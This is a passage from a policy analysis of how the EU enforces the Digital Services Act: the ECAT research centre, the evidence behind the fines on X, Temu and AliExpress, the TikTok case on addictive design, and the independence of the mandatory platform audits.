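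An inspector who confuses these questions can collect accurate data and still lose the case. If ten test accounts are shown harmful videos, that does not prove the filter failed, because exposure might have been far worse without it. The review helps to prevent such mistakes. But it synthesises other people's published studies, so it is good evidence that ECAT's researchers know the methods and weaker evidence that they can apply them to a company's internal systems.

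Two other pieces of work served the DSA more indirectly. ECAT's Arianna Sala presented an umbrella review (a review of existing reviews) on social media and adolescent mental health. A supervisor needs this kind of review to judge whether a platform's risk assessment has left out a plausible harm to minors, although it cannot establish that one company's algorithm causes the harm. ECAT's news page also mentions a report on how platforms give researchers access to public data. The Commission's cases against X, Meta and TikTok concern the same subject, but it is not publicly known whether the report contributed evidence to them.

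The third activity, networking, consists largely of workshops and exchanges with universities, companies, campaign groups and national authorities. ECAT also aims to become a hub for research that uses data obtained under the DSA.

### ECAT's part in investigations

No public document appears to credit ECAT with a specific finding against a named company. FedScoop reports that some of the centre's activities are confidential because they feed into open investigations, and that it helps draft the technical questions and requests the Commission sends to platforms. This work is useful, but an outsider who reads about a request to TikTok or X cannot tell which questions came from ECAT.

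The Commission's general secrecy about its cases makes this worse. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the Commission presumes that the evidence it collects, including its requests for information, should stay undisclosed. Even the decision behind the first fine, on X, became public in January 2026 only because a committee of the US House of Representatives released it. Alexandre Alaphilippe of EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit, had formally asked the Commission for the text. *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) reports that one reason given for withholding it was that publication "could jeopardize the willingness of undertakings to cooperate".

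Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A company that learned how officials run their test accounts could recognise the accounts and show them a cleaner feed, and internal data often contain trade secrets and personal information. These reasons are much weaker once a case has ended. The Commission could then publish a description of the method without the sensitive details and say which team carried it out. Until it does, other governments can copy ECAT's structure but will learn little from its practical experience.

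### The case for a permanent unit

The best argument for a permanent unit is that platforms change. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier studies that had used automated accounts to examine the app's recommendations, and found that the results reproduced poorly and soon went out of date. TikTok may have altered its system in the meantime, but the earlier studies also had flaws. In some, for instance, the accounts watched a smaller share of the videos they were supposed to like than of the irrelevant ones, which could easily have given the system the wrong signal.

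A consultant who delivers one report can do little about this, but a permanent team can keep its scripts and logs, repeat a test every few months and notice when a result changes. It can also compare platforms, and recognise an evasive answer from one company because another has already explained how a similar system works. The benefit to the EU depends on whether staff stay. In 2025, 92 of the 138 full-time equivalents working on enforcement were contract agents, who are not career officials.

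Confidentiality is another reason to use public employees. They have no other clients, so the Commission can show them data from competing companies without worrying that they will use it to win business from one of them. Academics would find confidentiality hard to accept because their careers depend on publishing.

The most familiar objection concerns pay. The Joint Research Centre advertised a data scientist post at ECAT for roughly €4,400 to €6,400 a month. Clara Helming of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies algorithms and their effects on society, told FedScoop that such salaries do not attract people from technology companies, and that ECAT seemed to employ mostly former academics. Academics can be excellent at designing experiments, but they are less likely to know how a large company's ranking system works in practice, or where its engineers keep test results they are reluctant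 to disclose. The AI Office has the same difficulty in recruiting.

ECAT is also small for its task. At the end of 2024 the Commission supervised 25 services, so ECAT's 35 staff amounted to 1.4 people per service, and they spent part of their time on research. A team of that size can hardly monitor every recommender system, so it has to concentrate on a few cases and rely on others to point out where to look.

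ECAT's distance from the case team seems a lesser problem. ECAT is based in Seville, and its staff answer to a different department from the Brussels officials who write the decisions, so they may find out too late that the lawyers needed a different measurement. But ECAT also has people in Brussels, and DG CONNECT has its own technical staff who can translate between the researchers and the lawyers. The separation also has some benefit, because researchers outside the enforcement department may find it easier to say that the evidence for a case is weak.

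The most important objection to ECAT as a precedent is that it has not publicly produced the kind of finding the first premise needs, one that has held up in court. Helming described its publications as mostly systematic reviews and traditional academic work, useful but not groundbreaking, and noted that they did not draw on its privileged access to platforms, possibly for legal reasons. That assessment dates from 2024, and the confidential work may be much better than the published work. ECAT's record supports a weaker version of the premise, that a regional body can recruit a competent research team within a couple of years, pay for supervision with a fee on the companies, and use the team to ask better questions.

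France organises such a team differently. In 2020 its government set up PEReN, a centre of expertise for digital regulation. PEReN's data scientists work for several ministries and independent regulators, including the competition, media and data protection authorities, and like ECAT it has no power to penalise companies. Sharing a team makes sense where no single authority has enough cases to keep specialists busy, which is probably true of most small states. But the authorities have to compete for the same few people, and an urgent investigation at one can delay the work of the others.

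## Testing a service from outside: the evidence behind the first fines

Most of ECAT's casework is confidential, but the fines on X, Temu and AliExpress show what the Commission has been able to prove about platforms. Much of the evidence came from outside testing, which means using a system and recording what it does, without access to its code or internal data. This needs little cooperation from the company, so a new regional inspectorate could start with it. Outside testing suits some questions much better than others, and the Commission has so far fined companies mostly over those it suits.

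### What counts as outside testing

If a website makes people wait three minutes for a file, an outside tester can time the wait, repeat the request on other days, and check whether a bigger file takes longer. The company's server code would show what the system does during the wait. Internal data would show how many people gave up, and internal documents might reveal who chose the delay and why.

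Outside testers can examine more than what appears on the screen. Part of a web page runs in the user's browser, so a tester can watch the messages that the browser exchanges with the company's servers and change the ones it sends. Test purchases are also a form of outside testing, because the tester uses the shop as a customer would and then examines what arrives. Complaints, customs records and interviews with experts also come from outside the company, but they don't come from testing the service.

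### X: the advertising archive

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches: a misleading "verified" badge, a deficient advertisement archive, and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. The evidence is in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the 183-page text that a US congressional committee released.

Outside testing mattered most for X's advertising archive. Article 39 of the DSA requires very large platforms to keep the advertisements they show in a public, searchable and reliable archive until a year after each one last appeared. The Commission's staff tried X's archive and found that every search required one country, one advertiser and a date range. People could therefore look up an advertiser they already suspected, but could not search for a product, a topic or the person who had paid. The results came as a spreadsheet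 that linked to the advertisements instead of showing them. A separate file, for users' own commercial posts, ran to 13 gigabytes, apparently because every entry appeared at least 57 times.

Each search also took three minutes and 20 seconds. The Commission's testers found that the tool released a report only after the browser had checked 100 times, at two-second intervals, whether it was ready. When they sent the 100 checks in quick succession, the report arrived in about 15 seconds. At the original speed, searching for one advertiser in all 27 member states would take an hour and a half. Fetching 100 reports one after another would take just over five and a half hours, compared with about 25 minutes at the faster speed.

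This was a well-designed test because it changed only the speed of the checks. X argued that its technical architecture prevented faster responses and that a redesign might cause inaccuracies, but the accelerated reports contained no errors. X had also confirmed the delay when it answered a request for information, saying that a report should take 3.334 minutes whatever its size and that engineers monitored this. Together, the test and the answer prove that the delay was unnecessary and built into the tool, but they are weaker evidence of motive. X denied slowing the tool on purpose. The Commission did not believe it, but negligence would have been enough for a fine.

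The archive was also incomplete. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the Institut des Systèmes Complexes in Paris, had a record of 31,362 advertisements that X showed to 151 users in France between September 2023 and April 2024. Bouchaud searched the archive for a random sample of 250 of them and found 58%. X objected that the sample was very small, but the margin of error for a random sample of that size is about six percentage points either way, so chance can't explain so many missing advertisements. X also objected that the study covered only France. That objection is stronger, because 151 French users may not see the same advertisements as everyone else.

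Bouchaud also checked 12,175 advertisements from 20 of the largest advertisers in France. One advertiser was missing from the archive altogether. The archive contained 5,768 of the other advertisers' 11,045 advertisements, which is 52%, or 47% if the missing advertiser is included.

X pointed to a more favourable result from the non-profit Mozilla Foundation and the research company CheckFirst. They had looked up ten advertisements the day after one user saw them. Bouchaud's sample covered more than seven months, and the gaps seem to appear later, for instance when X suspends an advertiser's account or the advertiser deletes it. The Commission found the same problem with a large advertiser in Germany. A report from 7 May 2024 listed more than 260 advertisements, but a report from 13 June on the same period was empty, even though some of the advertisements were less than a year old. Testers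 who checked only once, soon after an advertisement ran, could easily have concluded that the archive was complete.

Article 39 also requires a programming interface for the archive. The Commission's staff followed X's public instructions on six dates and got an error message, even with a subscription costing $100 a month. The Commission credits ECAT with a screenshot of the error from 26 April 2024, a small exception to the secrecy about the centre's casework. X blamed a bug, which it said it fixed on 13 July 2024, the day after the Commission adopted its preliminary findings. CheckFirst had reported the fault to X eight months earlier.

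When X complained that the case on the archive rested largely on the Mozilla report, the Commission replied that its own trials were the most important evidence. X also cited its auditor's positive conclusion on the archive, but the Commission did not accept it and noted that the auditor had also failed to get the interface working.

### X: the badge and researcher access

The case against X's blue checkmark combined outside observation with figures from the company. Twitter used to give the checkmark to notable accounts after confirming who ran them, whereas X sells subscribers one that looks almost the same. Anyone can compare the two designs, but to show that the new one misleads people, the Commission cited a survey by Madelyne Xiao and colleagues. More than half of the respondents wrongly believed that the checkmark still required proof of identity. The survey appeared in June 2023,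 two months before the strictest duties applied to X, and X disputed its value as evidence.

X also said that staff reviewed every application for the badge. The Commission took X's figures for applications and reviewers and assumed a working week of 40 to 60 hours. It calculated that a review lasted no more than 53 to 79 seconds on average, an estimate that no outside test could have produced.

The part about researchers depended even more on internal material. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) attributes €40 million of the fine to this part. Fabbri reports that X had rejected 95.8% of applications by May 2024. Rejected applicants could describe their own experience, but a survey would probably over-represent disappointed applicants, and only X had the full list of applicants.

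X's records and answers showed that it had admitted 12 researchers between August 2023 and May 2024, whereas Twitter's earlier programme had served thousands. Three employees reviewed the applications alongside other work. The Commission also found important flaws in X's internal reasons for four of the rejections, which X had never fully explained to the applicants.

X complained that the Commission had sent few requests for information to third parties. The Commission answered that it had relied mainly on its own evidence because the infringements were "self-explanatory". That description is mostly fair, so the case is limited evidence of the Commission's technical skill. An ordinary user could notice the long wait, the missing search options and the error message. Discovering that the delay was artificial took more expertise, but much less than explaining how a recommender system ranks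 posts would require.

The Commission dropped some of its points after X replied. It no longer treated the six-month limit on researchers' access as a breach in itself. It also stopped trying to prove separately that certain practices had discouraged researchers from applying, because X's other failures might have been the cause. Several researchers had said in interviews that these practices discouraged them. Interviews can establish that people were discouraged, but they are a poor way to separate the effects of several practices that occurred together.

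The decision also does not cover a harder part of the original investigation, which examines how X assesses and reduces its systemic risks and handles reports of illegal content. That part had not led to a fine by early December 2026.

### Temu: test purchases

On 28 May 2026 the Commission fined Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, €200 million for failing to assess its risks properly. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) describes the main evidence, which came from products that an independent testing organisation bought from Temu on the Commission's behalf. A very high percentage of the phone chargers failed basic electrical safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed a medium to high risk because they contained too much of a harmful chemical or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child.

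The Commission also used records from customs and market surveillance authorities, which showed high rates of non-compliance in the same categories. The results resembled those of BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, which had found phthalates (chemicals linked to reproductive harm) in toys from Temu at up to 240 times the legal limit. BEUC's complaints in May 2024 had helped start the investigation.

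The Commission fined Temu for its inadequate 2024 risk assessment, not for the sale of a dangerous charger. The Commission found that the assessment relied on general information about the industry instead of data about Temu's own marketplace, and underestimated the danger. It also found that Temu had not properly considered how its recommender system and a programme that pays influencers for sales could spread illegal products. The purchases gave the Commission an independent measurement to compare with the assessment.

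Such a comparison can work with only a few purchases. In an invented example, a marketplace's assessment implies that 5% of its chargers are unsafe, and a laboratory finds that five of the ten it tests are. If the true share were 5% and the buyers had picked at random, the laboratory would find five or more unsafe chargers about once in 16,000 attempts. The calculation fails if the buyers looked for suspicious products, because the failure rate would then be a poor guide to the rest of the catalogue. Customs records have a similar weakness if border officials concentrate on parcels they already distrust.

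The legal question probably did not require an exact rate. An assessment can be inadequate whether 40% or 80% of chargers are unsafe, provided the true share is far higher than the company supposed. Consumers deciding whether to buy a charger would need a better estimate, as would an authority comparing Temu with its competitors.

Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned its first assessment, not its current systems. Test purchases do go out of date, because they cover only the goods on sale at the time, but they are easy to repeat. The Commission accepted Temu's action plan in October 2026 and could check its effect by buying the same kinds of products again, chosen in the same way. A clear fall in the failure rate would be better evidence of improvement than Temu's own description of its new controls.

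The purchases do little to show that a regional body can build the skill to examine complex algorithms. Product-safety laboratories have long known how to test a charger, and a contractor did the testing here. Examining Temu's recommender system would be a better test of the Commission's skill. But the fine closed only one of the investigation's four parts, and Jahangir reported in May that the other three, on addictive design, transparency about recommender systems and researchers' access to data, were still open.

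### AliExpress: products that stayed on sale

The largest fine so far, €550 million, went to the Chinese marketplace AliExpress on 20 July 2026. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that investigators found counterfeit goods, unsafe toys and potentially dangerous cosmetics still on sale after someone had flagged them. This is evidence of how the company responds to flags, whereas buying an unflagged product shows only what is on sale. A few examples are enough to disprove a claim that the company always removes flagged products. To estimate how often it fails, inspectors would have to track what happens to a representative sample of flagged listings.

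The Commission noted that sellers alter their listings or return under new identities after a removal. A tester who sees a listing disappear should therefore search for the product again, perhaps by its photograph, before concluding that it is gone.

The Commission also tested AliExpress's recommendations and advertising, which can show illegal products to people who never searched for them. It concluded that the company had not adequately considered this risk. These tests come closer to examining an algorithm than the purchases from Temu do, but they cannot show how many of AliExpress's 193 million European users saw the products.

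The Commission also criticised AliExpress for overstating how well it detected and removed illegal products, relying on a single indicator, and failing to evaluate properly whether it had enough resources for monitoring. A single indicator can mislead even if it is accurate. Suppose a marketplace truthfully reports removing 95% of the illegal listings that users flag. If users flag only one illegal listing in ten, and the company finds none by itself, about 90% of the illegal listings stay up. Testers can discover this by looking for illegal products that nobody has flagged. They cannot judge from outside whether the company employs enough reviewers, because that depends on its workload and staffing.

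AliExpress replied that the fine did not reflect its "sound risk management framework" and recent improvements. It had made binding commitments in June 2025, which settled other parts of the case, including recommender systems and advertising transparency. Jahangir reports that the Commission found these commitments lacked specific, measurable targets and external verification. Vague targets make outside testing much less useful, because an inspector can hardly check a promise to improve detection the way they could check a promise to remove flagged toys within two days.

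### TikTok: proving that a design is addictive

The Commission has pursued TikTok over its advertising archive and the design of its app. The case about design is harder to prove. The archive raised questions similar to those about X's. The Commission issued preliminary findings on the archive in May 2025 and accepted TikTok's commitments that December, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

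In preliminary findings of 6 February 2026, the Commission objected to four features of TikTok: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system. In its view, TikTok had not adequately assessed how these could lead to compulsive use, especially by minors, and had disregarded warning signs such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also considered the safeguards weak, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time reminders and parents need time and skill to set up the parental controls. TikTok rejected the findings, and no fine had followed by early December 2026.

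A tester can quickly confirm that the next video starts by itself and that a reminder is easy to close. The dispute is about how these features affect people. Testers can't measure those effects with simulated users, which don't lose sleep or form habits. Researchers can study teenage volunteers, but those who let researchers record their phones may differ from other teenagers, or behave differently while someone is watching. TikTok's logs can show how many accounts registered to minors are active at two in the morning, and an A/B test could show whether people stop sooner when the app interrupts them.

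The Commission therefore used different evidence than in the marketplace cases. It drew on TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, its answers to requests for information, published research, and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. Fabbri suggests that proving addictive design may require investigative tools that the Commission did not use against X. Direct access to TikTok's databases under Article 72 would be an obvious one.

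The law may make the Commission's task easier, because the Commission does not have to show that TikTok has made any particular child addicted. Article 34 requires a proper assessment of the risks, so it might be enough to prove that TikTok had worrying figures on night-time use and left them out of its assessment. The case against Temu worked in roughly this way, but a laboratory could supply the missing facts in that case, while TikTok itself holds the most useful facts in this one.

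Evidence about cause matters more when the Commission has to choose a remedy. It has suggested that TikTok may need to disable endless scrolling over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender system. TikTok could reasonably ask for evidence that these changes would reduce compulsive use and not just move teenagers to another app. TikTok's own data could help show whether compulsive use on its app would fall, but finding out whether teenagers would move elsewhere would also require data from its competitors.

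### Where outside testing runs out

Outside testing works best when the law requires something that the public can use or see. Anyone can check, for example, whether a search tool accepts queries by topic. Several groups can test the same service independently. According to Jahangir, the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, found in its second annual report on systemic risks, published in July 2026, that outsiders consistently identified risks that the platforms' own assessments had missed. A small inspectorate can use such work to decide what to investigate.

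The tests still have to withstand challenge from the company's lawyers. X's advisers spent five days with the Commission's full file of about 3,800 documents, and used draft minutes to argue that Mozilla and CheckFirst had never meant their study as a test of legal compliance. The Commission replied that it could use any relevant evidence, whatever its original purpose. This reply worked partly because the Commission had repeated the important observations itself. An inspectorate that uses a finding from a charity or university should also repeat the important observations and keep its logs.

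Outside testing also depends partly on the company. X's terms of service prohibited automated collection of data, and one researcher told the European Commission that ethics boards were unlikely to approve projects that broke a platform's terms. X's official programming interface was a poor substitute because it omitted some public data. The Commission considers automated collection indispensable for studying recommender and advertising systems, since researchers have to vary what an account does and observe how the system reacts. A region that wanted outside testing would therefore need a law that stops companies from banning it, as well as powers to demand internal data.

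Even if the company does not interfere, outsiders usually need its data to measure how many people a harm reaches and its experiments to identify the cause, as in the earlier example of dieting videos. They also cannot test features before release, which is when the DSA already requires platforms to assess the most critical ones.

On the first premise, the three fines indicate only that the Commission can find visible faults, measure some of them carefully and answer a company's objections. It has not yet shown in a final decision that it can establish how a recommender system affects the people who use it. Starting with the easier cases was sensible under a new law, so choosing them is only weak evidence that the Commission lacks the skill for harder ones. A final decision on TikTok's design would be much stronger evidence either way.

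Even in the harder cases, outside tests help an inspector prepare to demand internal data. When the Commission asked X to confirm that its archive responded slowly, X gave a precise figure and admitted that engineers were monitoring it. A general question about whether the archive worked well might have produced a general assurance. An inspector who already has a measurement can ask the company to explain it and can recognise an answer that is inconsistent with it.

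## The mandatory independent audit and the independence of auditors

Outside testers see only what a service shows them, and the Commission's staff can examine only a few services closely each year. The yearly audit could make up for much of this, because auditors examine every very large platform, have a right to its internal data, and cost the Commission nothing. But the platform chooses and pays the auditor. The third premise of the argument from precedent, that private auditors can do part of the inspection work, therefore depends on whether these auditors will report what their clients would rather keep quiet.

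### How the audit cycle works

Under Article 37 of the DSA, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, the audit covers the duties in Chapter III of the law, which range from naming a contact point for the authorities to reducing systemic risks. It also covers any promises the platform has made under the EU's codes of conduct, for example on illegal hate speech. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) fills in the procedure, which runs roughly like this:

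1. The platform picks one audit firm or several and checks that they meet the legal conditions. Every firm involved, subcontractors included, has to be independent, but they need the required expertise only between them.
2. Both sides sign an agreement that lists the duties to audit, the timetable and a procedure for disputes. The auditor attaches it to the final report, so readers can see the terms.
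3. Before the work starts, the platform describes its internal controls, its algorithmic systems and the benchmarks by which it measures its own compliance.
4. The auditor chooses its methods and collects evidence. The platform must give it access to all the data it needs, including personal data, and to IT systems, test environments, staff, premises and subcontractors.
5. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty and an overall opinion. Where the result is not fully positive, it recommends measures and a timetable.
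6. The platform has one month to adopt an audit implementation report, which sets out what it will do. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give reasons and describe any alternative.
7. The platform sends both reports to the Commission and the national regulator, and publishes them within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential details from the public version.

On paper, the mandatory audit gives auditors every year what the Commission can compel only by formal decision, including entry to premises and explanations from engineers. The auditor must also report whether the platform cooperated.

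The DSA has three main independence rules for auditors. The auditor's fee must not depend on the result, and the auditor may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. The auditor also must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. Advising the platform on DSA compliance or moderating its content would disqualify a firm, but auditing the platform's financial accounts would not, so a firm can have a second, larger source of income from the same client.

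The platform itself judges whether the auditor it plans to hire is independent. In *Auditing platforms under the DSA*, the German think tank SNV asked for clearer rules on how platforms should do this. *Auditing Platforms under the Digital Services Act*, a commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, argues more fundamentally that the law should have let an independent body choose the auditor.

Auditors' declarations can also leave doubt about their independence. In X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), the advisory firm FTI Consulting declares that it checked for conflicts of interest and assigned only people who had not worked on any matter for X in the previous 12 months. Article 37 applies to the firm, not just to the people it assigns, and the declaration does not show whether FTI's other departments had done related work for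 X.

### One failed duty and the overall opinion

A "positive" conclusion means that the auditor has high, though not absolute, confidence that the platform complied with the duty. "Positive with comments" also means that the platform complied, but the auditor adds a remark on its benchmarks or suggests an improvement. "Negative" means that the platform did not comply. A single negative conclusion automatically makes the overall opinion negative, however minor the duty and however many others the platform fulfilled.

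This makes a good overall opinion very unlikely. Suppose an auditor judges 60 duties, and each has a 6% chance of a negative conclusion, which was about the average in the second round of audits. If the chances were independent, about 2% of platforms would have no negative conclusions (0.94⁶⁰ ≈ 0.02). Failures probably cluster in badly run companies, so the real share should be higher. Even so, readers can learn little about how serious a platform's problems are from the overall opinion, and much more from the conclusions on individual duties.

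Each audit must also check whether the previous year's audit followed the rules. A firm that conducted both audits must explain how it stayed objective about its own work. This applies to most second-year audits, because 17 of the first 19 services kept the same auditor.

### What the three rounds found

Most of the figures come from KPMG, an accounting firm that audits TikTok and audited AliExpress in the first round. Its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) therefore compares the firm's own work with that of its competitors. Anyone can check the counts against the published reports, but KPMG's view that results are steadily improving deserves more caution because it reflects well on a market in which the firm earns money.

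The table shows the first two rounds. The numbers of services for 2024 are a conversion of KPMG's percentages.

| | Published in 2024 | Published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 (Wikipedia) | 1 (Snapchat) |
| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 (Stripchat) |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 (Facebook, Instagram) |
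| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Three KPMG employees, Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), write in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* that every first-round report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions. Since a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, there should be 18 negative opinions. KPMG's chart shows only 16, apparently because the auditors of two services declined to give an overall opinion.

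Only X received a negative audit conclusion on Articles 34 and 35, the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. John Albert, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam's DSA Observatory, read all 19 audit reports to check their conclusions on these articles (Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). He does not sell audits and openly criticises how the system works.

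Both results are true because the platforms mostly failed on other duties, many of which are easier to check. In the first round, 36% of the conclusions on how platforms process reports of illegal content were negative, as were 31% of those on their yearly transparency reports. An auditor can sample user reports and count the late replies, or check whether a transparency report omits a required figure. No comparable test exists for whether a measure against a risk to public debate is "reasonable". According to Albert, auditors mostly limited themselves to procedure when assessing such measures, checking that the platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure. Fourteen services passed, some with comments. For the other four (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok), the auditors gave no conclusion on the main systemic-risk duties because the Commission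 was investigating. The small number of negative conclusions is therefore weak evidence that the platforms were handling their systemic risks well.

Findings of routine failures are still useful to a supervisor. In the second round, auditors reached negative conclusions in 43% of cases on the duty to tell people promptly what the platform decided about their report and how they can contest it, up from 15% the year before. Few outsiders could have measured that across so many services. The audits modestly support the third premise, because Commission staff would otherwise have had to do the counting.

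It is hard to know how much of the overall improvement was real. KPMG's totals leave out the duties that auditors did not judge, so a platform's record can improve because its auditor judged fewer of them. X went from several negative conclusions to none after a change of auditor, with ten duties left unjudged. The totals distort Wikipedia's record in the opposite direction. It had the highest share of negative conclusions in the second round, but its auditor gave one conclusion per article of the law, and KPMG counted that conclusion once for every duty within the article. Stripchat's auditor did not state an overall opinion, so KPMG inferred the platform's clean result from the individual conclusions. Temu and the pornography site XNXX had published no report by December 2025.

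On the duty to reduce systemic risks, KPMG's percentages for the second round correspond to seven positive conclusions, ten positive with comments, two negative and four services without a conclusion. So the auditors had become a little more willing to fail a platform on this duty, but they reached no conclusion on twice as many services as they failed.

The third round began to appear in late November 2026 and was still incomplete on 1 December, when Scott and Jahangir (2026) described it in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* for the news site Tech Policy Press. They don't sell audits, but they relied on their own search tool, which can miss passages with unexpected wording. They give no overall tally, but they report that many auditors again declined to judge duties under investigation, and that in a few cases the auditor plainly contradicted its client.

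### Disclaimers of opinion

In its first-round audit of Facebook, EY (Ernst & Young) gave no conclusion on 14 provisions that the Commission was investigating. The jurist Daniel Holznagel lists them in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. They include the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect minors, avoid deceptive design, handle reports of illegal content and give researchers access to public data. In its audit of TikTok, KPMG gave no conclusion on six provisions, most of them on the same subjects.

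EY wrote that it could not obtain enough evidence to form an opinion because the Commission might have significant evidence, unavailable to EY, that Facebook was not complying. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO, had recommended this approach in a position paper. Albert suspects that EY also had a further motive, since an auditor that reaches a clear conclusion may face legal or professional trouble if the Commission later decides otherwise.

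Auditors continued to leave matters under investigation out of their audits in 2026. KPMG said it could not assess TikTok's measures to protect minors, its transparency duties or its tools for reporting illegal content, because regulators in Brussels or Dublin were examining them. Deloitte left seven areas out of its audit of the Chinese online shop Shein, including how the company explains its recommender systems and lets users change them. It gave the same reason as EY, that the Commission keeps information from its proceedings confidential.

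Holznagel replies that Article 37 contains no permission to skip a duty because someone else is investigating it. He goes through the excuses that might apply and finds that none does:

- Confidential information can justify redactions in the public report, but the auditor still has to do the work.
- A platform's refusal to cooperate might prevent an audit, but EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully.
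- A company's right not to incriminate itself is limited, and in any case the auditors did not invoke it.

Auditors have some basis in the text. Under Article 37(5), a firm "unable to audit certain specific elements" must explain why, and the delegated regulation has a similar rule for cases where the auditor cannot reach sufficient assurance. The law therefore allows for gaps, and the dispute is about what counts as being unable. Holznagel's argument is stronger. Auditors never see all the evidence, since former employees, competitors and researchers may hold some of it, and the regulation requires a high level of confidence, not certainty. It also treats outside signs of trouble as a reason to examine a duty more closely, and an investigation by the Commission is about as clear a sign as an auditor could get.

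BDO, the accounting firm that audited X in the second round, had a somewhat better argument. In *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), BDO complains that it didn't have enough documents on the benchmarks behind the Commission's proceedings. If the Commission is applying an unpublished standard to a vague duty, an auditor may not know what compliance requires. But this can't explain every gap in BDO's audit. BDO reached no conclusion on X's compliance with the rules on deceptive design, the advertising archive and researchers' access to public data, although the Commission had announced its objections to X on all three in July 2024, more than a year before BDO finished. In December 2025 the Commission fined X for breaching all three.

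A careful negative audit conclusion on X's advertising archive would have helped the Commission. X's lawyers instead had a lenient one to quote, which the Commission dismissed without much difficulty. A regulator might still have some reason to prefer that auditors reach no conclusion on a duty under investigation, since every lenient conclusion gives the company's lawyers another document to quote.

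The gaps also grow with enforcement, because each new investigation removes duties from the audit, and some investigations last for years. KPMG did not judge TikTok's compliance with its duty to protect minors in 2024, and it again declined to judge the platform's measures for minors in 2026. If auditors continue this practice during court appeals, the duties that most worry the regulator will get the least independent scrutiny.

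### How X replaced its auditor

In its 2024 audit of X, FTI Consulting ignored the industry's advice and reached conclusions about how X handled systemic risks, even though the Commission was already investigating the matter. FTI protected itself by stating that its report was not meant to prejudge any official proceedings, which any of the other auditors could also have done.

According to Albert, FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X claimed to have assessed data-related risks separately but did not produce that assessment. FTI also criticised how X assessed "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", its policy of leaving some borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people. X had counted the policy only as a protection, but FTI expected it to consider also that leaving the posts up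 might do harm.

FTI also found that accounts with many followers or a "verified" badge appeared to receive different treatment under X's content rules. It left some other duties unjudged because it lacked evidence about X itself. For instance, it could not establish whether X handled reports of illegal content promptly and objectively. Article 37(5) most clearly allows this kind of gap, and a regulator can use it to direct its next request for information.

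X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on Articles 34 and 35. In its implementation report, X cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law requires, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the next audit, X hired BDO, which belonged to the industry group and followed the group's guidance.

BDO's report covers 75 requirements over a period of about ten months. BDO passed X on 51 of them, in some cases with comments, and gave no conclusion on the ten under investigation. For the other 14, X had reported no occurrences in the period, so BDO checked only the design of X's processes. One of these was the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. It would be surprising if a service of X's size had no such users in ten months, and one might have expected an auditor to pursue the point.

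BDO then called its overall opinion "Negative (Qualified)", although it had reached no negative conclusion and the delegated regulation reserves a negative opinion for platforms that fail at least one duty. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram faced the same difficulty and gave no overall opinion. A reader who saw only the overall opinions on X would think it had failed both its audits, and would miss that the second was much milder than the first.

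The timing does not prove that X dropped FTI because of the criticism. Companies also change auditors over price or working relations, and X did not have to give a reason. Still, X could have predicted the result, because it rejected the recommendations and then hired a firm whose industry group had already said that auditors should hold back in such cases.

FTI's later audits suggest the opposite. It found, for the second year in a row, that Pornhub did not comply with its duty to protect minors. It rejected Pornhub's argument that site-wide age checks would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. AliExpress left KPMG after the first round of audits, and by 2026 its auditor was FTI. AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its marketplace as "very low". FTI concluded that the company had not shown that its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit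 products were effective enough. The Commission had already fined AliExpress over such products in July 2026, so FTI was no longer taking much of a risk. Still, FTI reached a conclusion, whereas KPMG had declined in 2024 to judge the same company's compliance with its systemic-risk duties.

FTI also makes mistakes, even though it is willing to criticise its client. The positive conclusion on X's advertising archive that the Commission dismissed must have been FTI's, because BDO gave none. By using the archive, officials found a fault that FTI had missed.

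### The audit-capture argument

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2021), in *Taming the Few*, warned of capture when the DSA was still a proposal. Audit capture means that an auditor loses its independence because it depends on the firm it audits. Applied to the law as it now stands, the argument goes like this:

1. The platform chooses, pays and can replace its auditor.
2. The auditor wants to keep the client.
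3. The important duties are vague, so a lenient conclusion is hard to tell from an honest one.
4. Nobody penalises leniency enough to outweigh the wish to keep the client.
5. Auditors will therefore tend to go easy on their clients where the stakes are highest.

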